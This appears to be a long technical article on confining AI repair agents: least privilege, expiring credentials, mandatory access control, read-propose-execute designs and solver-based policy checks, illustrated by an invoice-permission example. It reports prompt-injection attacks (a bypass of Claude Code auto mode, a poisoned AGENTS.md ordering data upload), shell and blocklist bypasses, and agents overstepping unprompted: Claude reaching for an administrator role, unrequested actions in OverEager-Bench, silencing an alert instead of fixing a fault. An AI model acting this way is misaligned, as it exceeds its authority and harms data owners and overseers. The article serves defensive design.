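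Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger looked for a way around auto mode and soon found one. On 26 August, Rehberger published an attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in three of five runs, and a variant that succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they show that an attacker who is prepared to experiment can sometimes succeed.

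Incident repair is probably a hard case for such safeguards because the harmful action can be difficult to recognise. Sending a developer's cloud keys to an unknown server is wrong in almost any task, so a safeguard that examines actions has a good chance of catching it. But if a stranger's text convinces the agent to give the invoice role read access to `orders-all`, the safeguard can't determine whether that access is wrong without information about what the data's owner intended.

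## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

An agent that can't change the invoice role can't give that role access to `orders-all`, even if a stranger's text convinces it to try. Least privilege is hard to apply because somebody has to decide beforehand which rights the agent needs, and a debugging agent only finds out what it needs as it works.

AWS contrasts agents with ordinary programs. An engineer can read an ordinary program's source code, list the calls it makes and grant exactly those. An agent's code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will use or which resources it will use them on. When the invoice alert fires, nobody knows whether the repair requires changing the configuration, the permission file or the bucket's own access rules. The owner can grant access to all three, which is more than any single repair uses, or pick one, which will often leave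 the agent unable to make the repair.

AWS suggests asking how much damage the agent could do if it used every right it has. Operators can answer this before an incident, even if they can't yet tell which rights the agent will need. But this sets a lower standard, because the possible damage can be tolerable even when the agent has more rights than it needs.

### An identity of its own

Developers often run coding agents under their own accounts. A developer's role may allow every storage operation because the developer knows what not to delete. An agent that inherits the role may not know this, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. In its July 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a stated purpose and a named human owner. Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password similarly argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach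 data no one approved* that whoever authorised an agent's access should answer for what the agent does with it.

Giving an agent its own identity also lets investigators distinguish its changes from a person's in the logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that they can't do this if the agent uses that person's role. It also recommends rules that stop agents from switching into roles reserved for people. Without such rules, an agent with limited permissions could switch into an administrator's role.

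An agent that works for a particular user can carry a token that identifies both the user and the agent. The service it contacts can then check the user's rights, and the agent never receives the user's credentials. This doesn't help when an alarm starts a repair agent, because there is no user whose rights could limit it. The agent's access then depends on the rights of its own identity.

### Narrow rights that expire

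Microsoft advises limiting those rights by resource, by data and by operation. The invoice agent might be allowed to read and write files in `invoices/` but not delete them, and have no access to customer records. An agent's access tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks harmless, later wants the agent to fix what it finds, and grants more write access than it intended. Roles that are reasonable separately can also be dangerous in combination, so Microsoft recommends analysing them together, as a calculation of effective rights does.

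The team can narrow the rights further for each task. On AWS, software can exchange a role for a temporary credential with a *session policy*, a list of permissions that applies only to that credential. The credential then allows only actions that both the role and the session policy allow. A permissions boundary limits a role in the same way, but it stays attached to the role, whereas the session policy can change with every tool call. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. The invoice agent could investigate with a credential that can only read logs and files, then receive another that can write one file.

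Code that the model can't influence has to choose *S*. If the model can request its own credentials, it can request all of *R*, and the session policy then restricts nothing.

A stolen credential becomes useless once it expires. Expiry also deals with permissions that remain valid after the subtask they were granted for ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes this problem as lingering authority. A system called PORTICO withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it closes.

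But when the agent's credentials expire, any access it granted to others remains until somebody removes it. If the agent writes the all-buckets rule three minutes into a 15-minute session, the invoice service still has access to every bucket the next morning.

Agent access that outlasts the task seems common, although the figures come from a vendor. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 40% of developers give agents such access. In May and June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half of the respondents were developers and half worked in IT or security. Among developers who use agents, 33% reported a security incident or breach at their company involving non-human accounts with too many rights. Those accounts include ordinary service accounts and API keys, so the figure doesn't show that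 agents caused the incidents. Of all respondents, 47% wanted credentials that expire after each task, which 1Password sells.

### Tool lists and the way around them

A fixed list of tools limits what the agent can do with its credentials. If the invoice agent's only tools restart a service and correct a configuration value, it can't write an access rule, even if its credentials would allow it. Microsoft recommends exposing only an approved set of tools and explicitly listing any that have a large impact.

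An agent with a general-purpose shell can bypass restrictions placed on its tools. AWS's managed tool servers, for example, mark every request that passes through them. An administrator can write a rule that blocks marked deletion requests, so that a developer can delete files but the developer's agent can't. If the agent instead types the equivalent command into a shell, the request carries no mark, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent is limited only by its credential's permissions.

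Listing forbidden commands is weaker than listing permitted tools, because there are usually several ways to do the same thing. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system that uses a language model to propose ways around a list of forbidden commands and then tries them in an isolated test environment. Of the 1,709 such lists from GitHub tested with the system, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

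### Asking for more

Temporary elevation best suits a debugging agent because nobody has to predict which permissions it will need. The agent starts with few rights, requests another when it has a reason, and loses it after the operation. The invoice agent would read the log and then ask to add a rule for `orders-all`. If the request goes to the owner of the order data, the decision rests with the one person who knows whether the service should have access. Temporary elevation also avoids giving the agent a standing right to edit policies, which an outsider could exploit at any time.

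Approval has to cover an exact change, because approving "fix the invoice permissions" would also allow a rule that grants access to every storage bucket. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

One mistake AWS lists is widening an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether the access was legitimate. This is the invoice problem again, but here the agent's own permissions grow.

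Periodic reviews can find surplus rights. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends using activity logs to identify rights that an agent hasn't used, and having people judge whether it still needs them. Human judgment is especially important for repair agents, because the right to restore a database, for example, may go unused for a year and then be essential.

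### Removing one permission at a time

Activity logs record the access an agent used, which may be more than it needed. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a permission is needed by removing it and running the task again.

The paper applies this to rule files such as `AGENTS.md`, which contain instructions for coding agents working in a repository. An attacker who can edit such a file can add their own instructions. In its example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.

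Aletheia then runs the task four times, once with all three permissions and once with each of them missing. Every run starts from the same files and keeps the demand in the rule file, but a sandbox blocks whatever the missing permission covered. Afterwards, ordinary tests check whether the agent renamed the function correctly.

Write *C* for the full set-up, *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> for the set-up without permission *p*, and *A*(*C*) for the operations that *C* allows. Aletheia counts *p* as unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

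- the result under *C* passes the tests
- the result under *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> passes the same tests
- *A*(*C*<sup>−*p*</sup>) ⊊ *A*(*C*), meaning that removing *p* really took some access away

The third condition is there because permissions overlap. Removing the right to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. Checking a file that requests *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious if even one permission is unnecessary.

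Using GPT-5.5, Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in the test and 3 of the 85 benign ones (3.5%). Shi and colleagues measured time and cost only on the benign files, which averaged 44.35 seconds and US$0.22 each.

The perfect detection rate depends heavily on the task. Every run used the same small renaming job, which needs hardly any access and never requires uploading files or reading credentials. A task that legitimately needs the network, such as publishing a package, would be a harder test. The low rate of false alarms probably also depends on the baseline permissions that every run keeps, such as editing source files and using the development tools. If a benign file requests only permissions already in the baseline, removing the request doesn't reduce the agent's access, so it can't raise an alarm. With three false alarms in 85 files, the true rate could still be about 10%.

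The same procedure could remove excess rights from a grant. Suppose the agent has given the invoice service all ten rights on `orders-all` and `payroll`, listed separately. Eleven runs of the job would identify the nine it doesn't use, even though the ten rights can be combined into 1,024 possible grants. However, the procedure would fail on the all-buckets rule. Removing that rule breaks the job, so the second condition fails and the rule isn't flagged, although the job needs almost none of the access it gives. Someone would first have to split the wildcard into separate rights.

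Other limits come from the method itself. If either of two rights is enough for the job, each looks unnecessary on its own, but the job fails when both are removed. A right that the service uses only at the end of the month looks unnecessary on any other night. Shi and colleagues also point out that a failed run doesn't prove a permission was needed, since the agent may have failed for another reason. The test also can't show whether the order data's owner objects.

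### Rules the agent cannot change

Under *mandatory access control*, every program must follow a central set of rules that it cannot relax, even for its own files. SELinux works this way, and in January 2026 Ji and colleagues built a version for agents called SEAgent. Ordinary code outside the model enforces the rules, so text that influences the model doesn't change them.

SEAgent builds a graph as the agent works, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and the flows of information between them as arrows. Every tool has five labels: what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. A policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the operation, refuse it or ask the user. One policy refuses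 any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows from unfiltered external information.

Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the policies, starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches. If none matches, the call goes ahead, so any gap in the policies lets calls through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, refusing by default. The agent can't loosen the rules, but when SEAgent asks the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern from then on, so someone who is tired of the questions can add a permanent exception.

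The researchers tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and on ordinary tasks from a benchmark called API-Bank:

| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, InjecAgent | 7.2% to 80.0%, depending on the category | 0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, one or two tools | – | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, three or more tools | – | 5.1% |
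| Tokens per task, with SEAgent's memory component | 3,559 to 3,785 | 4,811 to 5,026 |
| Time per task, with SEAgent's memory component | 1.8 to 2.0 seconds | 3.1 to 5.8 seconds |

SEAgent checks its policies in less than a hundredth of a second. Most of the overhead comes from its memory component, a language model that selects which earlier exchanges the agent sees. With this component, average correctness on API-Bank fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than an unprotected system, but it enforced no policies in those tests because the tools were simulated.

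The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote four policies for the types of attack they then tested, and people checked the labels. The tests show only that the rules hold when the labels are right.

The hard part for a repair agent is labeling its tools correctly. Suppose the invoice team labels its log reader as local, which seems natural for the company's own logs. The policy on external information then doesn't apply, and a diagnosis planted by a customer can steer the agent. If the team instead labels the logs as external and unfiltered, SEAgent blocks every sensitive change after the agent has read them, which rules out most repairs. The two tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked failed for much the same reason, because the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues would relabel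 Wikipedia as trusted, but a team can't accurately label logs that way if they contain strangers' text, unless something like AIOpsShield has hidden the text first.

### Escalation without an attacker

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation to include any action beyond what the request requires, but they assume that agents escalate only under adversarial input. Claude's attempt to use an administrator role for a billing task fits their definition, even though no attacker was involved.

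Rashidi describes OverEager-Bench, which measured how often agents took unrequested actions during harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Many of these actions probably widened nobody's access, so the rate doesn't measure how often agents grant too much access. But each action went beyond the request without an attacker's help, which the assumption rules out.

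The assumption also shaped the defence. Each of the four policies looks for a path that starts from an untrusted source or from private data. An agent that reads a trusted log and writes the all-buckets rule matches none of them, so SEAgent lets it through. The policy language could cover this case with a rule that ignores where the information came from:

```
Goal ask
Path agent:$A -> tool:$B
Rule B.action=="WRITE" AND B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
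```

A person would then have to confirm every highly sensitive write, whatever prompted it. So the assumption limits what Ji and colleagues tested more than it limits what SEAgent could do. The drawback is that users would have to answer a question at every permission repair, and the evaluation doesn't measure how many questions they would get or how carefully they would answer.

### More refusals, more requests

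The most practical objection to tight limits may be that an agent with fewer rights is refused more often, and each refusal is another occasion to grant it more access. Rashidi summarises a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that agent software often offers a choice between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Under pressure, many teams will presumably choose unrestricted access.

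1Password's survey also supports the objection. The most common problem with non-human credentials, reported by 38% of respondents, was service disruption or delay from causes such as expired or revoked credentials, while 27% reported incidents involving excessive rights. Credentials that expire after every task would create many more chances for disruption unless they are renewed automatically.

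Denying an agent access is useful if it leads to a precise request, because someone can then reject that request, whereas nobody gets to decide on excess access the agent already has. Teams can reduce the number of requests by approving a short list of common repairs in advance. This won't help much with unusual faults, where the agent's needs are hardest to predict and the approver may be asleep.

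### When the policy itself is wrong

All these mechanisms enforce a policy that somebody wrote. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey treats the policy as correct, and that none of the papers examines what happens when a policy mistakenly grants too much access. Rashidi thinks such mistakes are plausibly at least as large a risk as failed enforcement.

That's a reasonable guess, but the survey has no measurements to support it. Rashidi infers the gap from what is missing in 39 papers and acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive. ShellSieve arguably already measures one version of the problem, since a list that forbids one command but omits its equivalent is a badly written policy, even if the software enforces it correctly. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's models dropped prohibitions when translating plain English into rules, which is another reason to take the concern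 seriously.

Overlapping limits reduce the damage from a single mistake. If a role's policy, its permissions boundary and the session policy must all allow an action, one careless wildcard isn't enough to permit it. This works best when different people write the limits. If one person writes all three without realising that a bucket's own access rules can grant access, all three may have the same gap.

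### Misusing rights the task needs

Even under a correct policy, an agent can misuse the rights its task requires. An agent that repairs missing permissions, for example, has to be able to change permissions. Rashidi argues more generally that access control determines whether an action is allowed, not whether the agent should take it now. None of the access-control papers in the survey tested its mechanism against overeager actions.

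Narrower permissions prevent some unnecessary grants, but not all. Kubernetes can limit its `bind` permission to named roles. Similarly, a tool could let the invoice agent add read access to one bucket from a short list, which would prevent it from adding a rule that covers all buckets. But if `orders-all` is on the list, the agent can still grant access to it when the real fault was a mistyped name.

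## How can reading a system be separated from changing it?

The repair agent in the invoice example reads a log that strangers can write to, and then edits a policy. Narrower permissions reduce what it can edit, but the same program still reads the log and makes the edits. A team can instead split the work so that the program that reads strangers' text can't change anything itself.

### Biba's integrity levels

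The principle goes back to Biba's integrity model, described in MITRE's 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Military security rules at the time mostly governed who could read secrets. Biba's model governs who can change information that others rely on, such as a database of transport routes that anyone may read but that must be correct in an emergency.

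Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, written here as *i*. For data, the level depends on how much damage sabotage could do. For programs, it depends on how far their users can be trusted. The strict version of the model has two main rules:

- a program *s* may read data *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)
- a program *s* may modify data *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

The invoice agent reads the log, so *i*(agent) ≤ *i*(log). It also edits the policy, so *i*(policy) ≤ *i*(agent). Therefore *i*(policy) ≤ *i*(log), so the team should trust the policy no more than a log that any customer can write to. If the team needs to trust the policy more than that, the agent has to lose either its right to read the log or its right to edit the policy.

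The rules still apply when one agent passes its diagnosis to another. MITRE proves that information can never reach a higher level than the one it started from, however many programs pass it along. Under these rules, the coding agent that trusted a fix from Sentry's Seer could not have used that fix to change anything more trusted than the original crash report.

Strict integrity would also make automated repair impossible, because no program trusted to edit the policy could read anything based on the log. One of the report's two looser versions, the *low-water mark* policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The invoice agent could then edit the policy only until it opened the log. Under this policy, a program can easily lock itself out of files it needs, and only a restart restores its level.

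Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, as long as it writes only at that level or below. The program must check what it reads, because no outside rule does. This policy most closely matches an executor, the separate component that has the right to make changes and reads proposals from an untrusted agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent must have "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

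- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The original invoice agent has all three. Without permission to change anything or contact the outside world, it would have only the first two.

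The Rule of Two also covers leaks, which Biba's model does not. A read-only agent that can reach the internet could send customers' orders to a stranger without breaking either of Biba's rules. But Meta counts the properties separately for each session, and a fresh context window starts a new session. An agent in a second session could therefore act on the first session's diagnosis if the team considers it trustworthy, whereas in Biba's model the diagnosis would keep its low integrity level.

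Meta warns that the rule isn't enough to protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. It also expects problems with background processes, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. A repair at three in the morning is one example.

### Read, propose, execute

A repair system that separates reading from writing works roughly like this:

1. An alert starts the diagnosing agent. Its credentials let it read logs, code and settings, but change none of them.
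2. The agent submits a proposal in a fixed format. It names one action from a list, a target, any parameters and the evidence.
3. The executor, an ordinary program that holds the write credential, checks the proposal against fixed rules. These cover which actions and targets are allowed, how large a change may be, and whether the system has changed since the agent looked. The executor then rejects the proposal, asks a person or continues.
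4. The executor saves the current state and makes the change itself.
5. It watches the system for a set period and restores the saved state if things get worse.

MITRE sets three requirements for the component that decides on access, and all three make sense for the executor. Every change must go through it, nobody can alter it without authorization, and someone must be able to prove that it enforces its rules. An agent that also has a shell with a developer's credentials violates the first requirement. The third is a good reason to keep language models out of the executor.

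Rollback works less well for permissions than for most changes. A rollback triggered by a rise in errors won't catch excess access, because excess access doesn't cause errors. Restoring the old policy also can't undo the exposure of data that somebody has already read. Giving each grant an expiry date is safer than relying on a trigger, because the access ends unless somebody decides to keep it.

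The agent could still get around the executor by changing something that controls access, triggers repairs or records what happened. Several things therefore belong outside its write scope:

| What the agent should not be able to change | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Access policies and role assignments | Grant access without the executor |
| Logs | Erase traces of a change, or leave a false diagnosis for the next agent |
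| Alert rules | Clear the reported fault by switching off the alert |
| Pipeline definitions, and the scripts and folders they use | Have the pipeline make a change with its stronger credentials |
| Its own settings | Turn on autonomous mode or add tools |
| The executor's rules and saved states | Permit new actions, or make a rollback install a policy of its choice |

Alert rules are easy to forget because people tend to think of them as monitoring rather than security. But if an agent works in a loop that ends when the alert stops, it can end the loop by raising the alert's threshold instead of fixing the problem, even if no attacker prompts it to.

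### The invoice repair, redesigned

Suppose the diagnosing agent can read the service's logs, the folder `invoices/` and its change history. The executor accepts two kinds of proposal. `set_bucket` changes the configured bucket name to either `orders-eu` or `orders-all`. `grant_read` gives the invoice role read access to one bucket from a list that contains only `orders-all`.

After the nightly job fails, the agent might submit this:

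```
{ "action": "grant_read",
  "role": "invoice-service",
  "bucket": "orders-all",
  "expires_hours": 24,
  "evidence": "a commit switched the bucket" }
```

The executor checks the role and bucket, and confirms in the access log that the system refused this request. It asks the owner of the order data whether the invoice service may read orders from every region for 24 hours. The executor writes the question from the fields it has checked and shows the agent's explanation separately, because a false explanation can contain accurate details, as Pasquini and colleagues found. If the owner agrees, the executor adds the rule and reruns the job. The grant expires after a day unless somebody makes it permanent. If it expires, the alert returns and the team has to decide what to do.

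This executor can apply only one of the 512 grants that would have passed the original re-test. The agent cannot express the all-buckets rule. It may still propose the one grant when the name was only mistyped, but the owner can refuse. However, somebody has to write and maintain the executor, and the invoices may have to wait until the owner wakes up.

### Short action lists in tests

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, built a system of this kind for slow services on Kubernetes. It can do only four things:

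- add one copy of a service
- raise a service's processor allowance by up to a tenth of a core
- evict one pod from a crowded machine
- return a service to the software version that ran before a recent update

A language model, or a simpler rule-based planner, receives a structured summary of the fault and returns one action. Ordinary code rejects the action if it is not on the list of allowed actions, exceeds set limits, or has a target on a deny-list.

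The researchers ran 78 recorded model responses through these checks. The code allowed 77 and rejected one, which asked for three extra copies. It also rejected all 11 hostile inputs, including a command to delete a namespace and a request for 99 copies. All 11 were malformed, off the list or over a limit, and none was a permitted action proposed for a bad reason, so the result confirms only that the code enforces its own rules.

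On a live cluster, the researchers installed a faulty software version ten times, and the rule-based planner selected a return to the old version every time. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing. When a different fault slowed the whole application, Claude Sonnet identified the service responsible in all five runs. Every change formally needed approval, but the test software approved whatever passed the checks, so the experiment included no human judgement. Automatic rollback covered only the first two actions on the list.

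*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) compared a restricted agent with an unrestricted one. The restricted system can take seven actions: restarting a service, diverting traffic from it, restoring that traffic, cutting off a failing dependency, limiting requests, changing capacity and returning to an earlier configuration. Each action comes with a description of how to repeat, reverse or compensate for it, and the executor blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them. One agent diagnoses with read-only access, another plans, and a third can review the plan. All three ran on GPT-4, now an old model.

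| Set-up | Harmful in simulation | Harmful on live test systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted command-line tools | 77% of 100 incidents | 90% of 30 |
| Seven actions, checked by the executor | 24% of 100 | 0% of 30 |
| The same, with a reviewing agent | 4% of 100 | 0% of 60 |

The live results are impressive, but the longest run of incidents without harm in the bottom row, 50 on one application, is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to 7%. The 24% may be more informative, because that share of incidents ended in harm even though the agents in that row could use only permitted actions. Bindschaedler attributes the higher simulated rates to worst-case assumptions, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the unrestricted agent did more harm live than in simulation.

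The experiment counted harm only when response times or errors got more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. By this measure, an agent that gave the invoice service access to every bucket would have done no harm. The experiment is good evidence that short action lists prevent outages, but it didn't measure changes in access.

The separation also takes time. The models needed about 13 seconds per incident, so a service that Kubernetes could restart in 10 seconds took about 23 seconds to restart.

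### Letting the agent do nothing

An agent that can only propose repairs may propose one even when it doesn't know what is wrong. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds three options: escalating to a person, waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. Its system learns from past incidents to repair as many faults as possible while keeping the expected rate of false repairs (those that fail or make the incident worse) below a limit.

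The system scores each possible repair on how far its effects would spread, how hard it would be to undo and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects any repair that scores badly on even one of these. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects more services and is harder to reverse.

On a practice application with 41 services, the system had a false-repair rate of 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook, and a success rate of 78.6%, compared with 76.1%. The system passed 36.5% of decisions to a person, and incidents that the person then resolved counted as successes. If the false-repair rate covers all decisions, as its definition suggests, much of the improvement could come from acting less often. A runbook that handed over the same share of cases at random would have a false-repair rate of about 11.6%.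 Other learned methods that escalated equally often had higher false-repair rates than the system, from 13.8% to 14.8%.

The limit isn't a guarantee either. The 11.2% came from a run with ε set to 10%, and the rate was 7.8% when the researchers lowered ε to 5%, so both rates exceeded ε. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the limit depends on future incidents resembling past ones.

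These risk scores would work badly for permission changes. The system learns how far an action's effects spread by checking whether other services slow down or fail within 60 seconds. The all-buckets rule doesn't slow or break other services and takes seconds to delete, so the system would probably score it as contained and easy to undo. A useful score would have to compare what the old and new policies allow.

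The system also asks for help less often when the on-call engineers are busy. It escalates 27.8% of decisions at half load but only 2.8% at 80% load. This may be sensible for restarts, but for access grants the system would rarely ask anyone when the engineers are busy. An outsider who can trigger alerts can also add to the engineers' load, making the system less likely to ask them.

### When the proposal is a patch

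GitHub uses the same separation in Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents in Actions. GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, "agents run read-only and request actions via structured output", and separate jobs with write permissions carry out the requests.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a system that stores an agent's requested changes until the agent has finished, then filters them. Another AI agent, without write access, checks them for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds none, the write jobs start, each with only the permissions for its own task, so the job that posts comments can't change code. By default, a run can open one pull request and add up to three labels. The agent can also report that it did nothing or that it lacked data.

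A pull request can contain almost any change to a repository, which makes this system far more flexible than one with four or seven actions. But the narrow rule and the all-buckets rule would both be valid pull requests, so the team depends on the detecting agent and whoever merges the change to catch the bad repair. By default, the detecting agent uses the same AI engine as the agent that wrote the patch, so text that misled one might mislead the other. It also looks mainly for signs of attack, and a patch that grants too much access by mistake may not show any. Teams can add their own instructions and scanners, and should probably tell the detecting agent to examine permission files.

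Owners can also allow outputs that start other workflows or agent sessions. The first agent then effectively gains the permissions of those workflows. GitHub states that the separation doesn't protect against misconfigured permissions.

### False diagnoses in valid proposals

It is much easier for an executor to check what a proposal would do than whether the reason for it is true. For example, ARBITER's rule-based planner proposes returning to the previous version if a service becomes too slow within 240 seconds of an update. Suppose a team installs a security patch and an outsider immediately slows the service by flooding it with requests that take a lot of computation. The patch would look like the cause, and the executor would bring back the vulnerability because returning to the previous version is a permitted action.

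Habibi and Leon-Garcia didn't test this attack. In normal use, a person would have to approve the change, but that person would see the same misleading evidence. The resulting change is one of the remedies that Pasquini and colleagues got agents to adopt by planting text, but this attack needs no planted text. Hiding outsiders' text from the agent wouldn't help, because the slow requests are real.

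Bindschaedler excludes prompt injection and compromised telemetry from the threats the system is meant to handle. When the executor rejects a plan, it tells the planner which rule the plan broke, and the planner can try up to three times. This feedback is useful after an honest mistake, but it could also help an attacker, because a misled planner can use it to find a version that passes.

Executors can verify some facts independently, as the invoice executor does when it looks for the refusal in the access log. They could also refuse to restore versions with known vulnerabilities. Each rule prevents a bad outcome that somebody anticipated. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, replacing the diagnosis with a random one in 30% of incidents raised the false-repair rate only from 11.2% to 15.1%. But an attacker would choose the diagnosis that leads to the repair they want, which is harder to withstand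 than random errors.

### Repairs that aren't on the list

None of ARBITER's four actions or Bindschaedler's seven can add a permission. Rolling back to an earlier configuration would fix the invoice service if somebody had mistyped the bucket name, but neither system could make the repair if the team meant to switch buckets. If the permission files count as configuration, a rollback could also undo a restriction that somebody had added for good reason.

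Organisations can add actions to Bindschaedler's system if they specify how to undo each one. For `grant_read`, deleting the rule ends the access but can't undo any reading that has already happened. It would be more accurate to classify the action as irreversible, so that an operator has to authorise it.

How much freedom an action's parameters allow matters more than the number of actions. If an executor has only one action, `apply_policy`, but accepts any policy as its parameter, the agent regains all the access that the separation removed. Each extra repair that the team wants to automate adds some pressure to allow broader parameters.

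### The executor as a target

The executor needs the rights for every repair it can make, so it is a more valuable target than the diagnosing agent. It also resembles Hardy's compiler because it uses its own authority on behalf of a program that has none. GitHub limits the damage by dividing write permissions among separate jobs. A team could similarly give `set_bucket` and `grant_read` separate credentials.

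The executor should also take as little as possible from the proposal. In ARBITER's tests, models sometimes named the wrong Kubernetes namespace, but this had no effect because the executor ignores that field and takes the namespace from its own configuration.

Whatever the executor relies on needs protection too. Bindschaedler's executor uses a map of service dependencies to decide which services an agent may touch. The system builds this map from records of past requests. If it records only half the requests, the map includes only 46% of the connections. Bindschaedler warns that the executor can't correct for errors in the map.

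### Whether such agents should run at all

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI on checking someone else's code for security problems, a task that companies often advertise. Instructions planted in the material the agents read led them to run malicious commands on the user's machine.

The institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or has access to security-critical environments, including configuration files and remote services. It gives the same advice if an automated pipeline uses the agent's output without sanitising it, or if the output informs security-critical decisions. It considers human oversight inadequate because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and get tired of prompts.

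ARBITER's language model comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It runs no code, receives only a structured summary and can reach the cluster only through the checks. The redesigned invoice agent doesn't meet them, because it reads logs that contain text written by strangers, has access to configuration files and informs a decision about who may read customers' orders.

Supporters of bounded use accept that an outsider may take control of the model, and rely on the executor to limit what the outsider can then do. An outsider with complete control of ARBITER's model could add a copy of a service, raise a processor allowance slightly, evict a pod or bring back an old version. That could be a nuisance, or worse if the old version is vulnerable, but the owner can work out the possibilities beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that a valid credential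 doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take, and that security teams must keep its tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in concluding that companies can use them safely.

AI Now's demonstration is strong evidence against giving such agents code execution, but weaker evidence against designs like ARBITER, where the model can't execute code. The safety of permission repairs depends largely on the worst proposal the executor would accept. If the owner of the order data can't tolerate even one day of mistaken access to `orders-all`, the team should leave `grant_read` off the list and let the agent report only that a permission seems to be missing.

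## Which checks catch a fix that grants too much?

If the team does let an agent repair permissions, something has to check each repair before it takes effect. Re-running the job isn't enough, because all 512 grants in the earlier example pass that test. A scanner can miss surplus access, as it did with the repairs in *TerraProbe*. A solver can work out what access a repair adds. A person or a second AI model can also review the repair, but this takes judgement, and measurements of how well they do it vary enormously.

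### Asking for a request that used to fail

To compare an old policy *P* with a new policy *P′*, a checker looks for a request *q* that the new policy allows and the old one refuses:

*q* ∈ *A*(*P′*) and *q* ∉ *A*(*P*)

As before, *A*(*P*) is the set of requests that *P* allows. If the checker finds a request *q* that is allowed after the change but was not allowed before it, the change has added access, and *q* is an example of that access.

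A bucket can hold any number of files with any names, so the checker can't try every request. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a logical formula containing unknowns and looks for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. The checker turns each policy into a formula whose unknowns are who makes the request, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the time or IP address. AWS offers this kind of comparison as the check for new access in its IAM Access Analyzer.

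For the invoice service, the formulas amount to this:

```
old policy:    read, from orders-eu
narrow repair: read, from orders-eu or orders-all
wildcard:      any storage action, on any bucket
```

When the checker compares the narrow repair with the old policy, the solver finds a request to read a file in `orders-all`. When the checker compares the wildcard with the old policy, the solver might find a request to delete a payroll file, but it might equally find the same harmless-looking read, since it needs only one example.

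Both repairs fail the check because any working repair of a missing permission must allow a request that the old policy refused. The team can use this comparison to tell whether a change affects access, but not whether it grants too much.

The invoice team can check whether a fix grants too much by comparing it with a *ceiling*, a separate policy that sets the most access the role should ever have. For example, the team and the owner of the order data might agree that the service may read files in `orders-eu` and `orders-all` and do nothing else.

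| Repair | Compared with the old policy | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the bucket name | Passes | Passes |
| Grant read access to `orders-all` | Fails: the service can now read `orders-all` | Passes |
| Grant all access to all buckets | Fails | Fails: the service could delete files in `payroll`, for example |

Only one of the 512 grants stays within this ceiling. The team would need nine tests that expect a refusal to rule out the other 511, and those tests would cover only the two buckets in the example, while the solver also covers buckets that nobody thought of.

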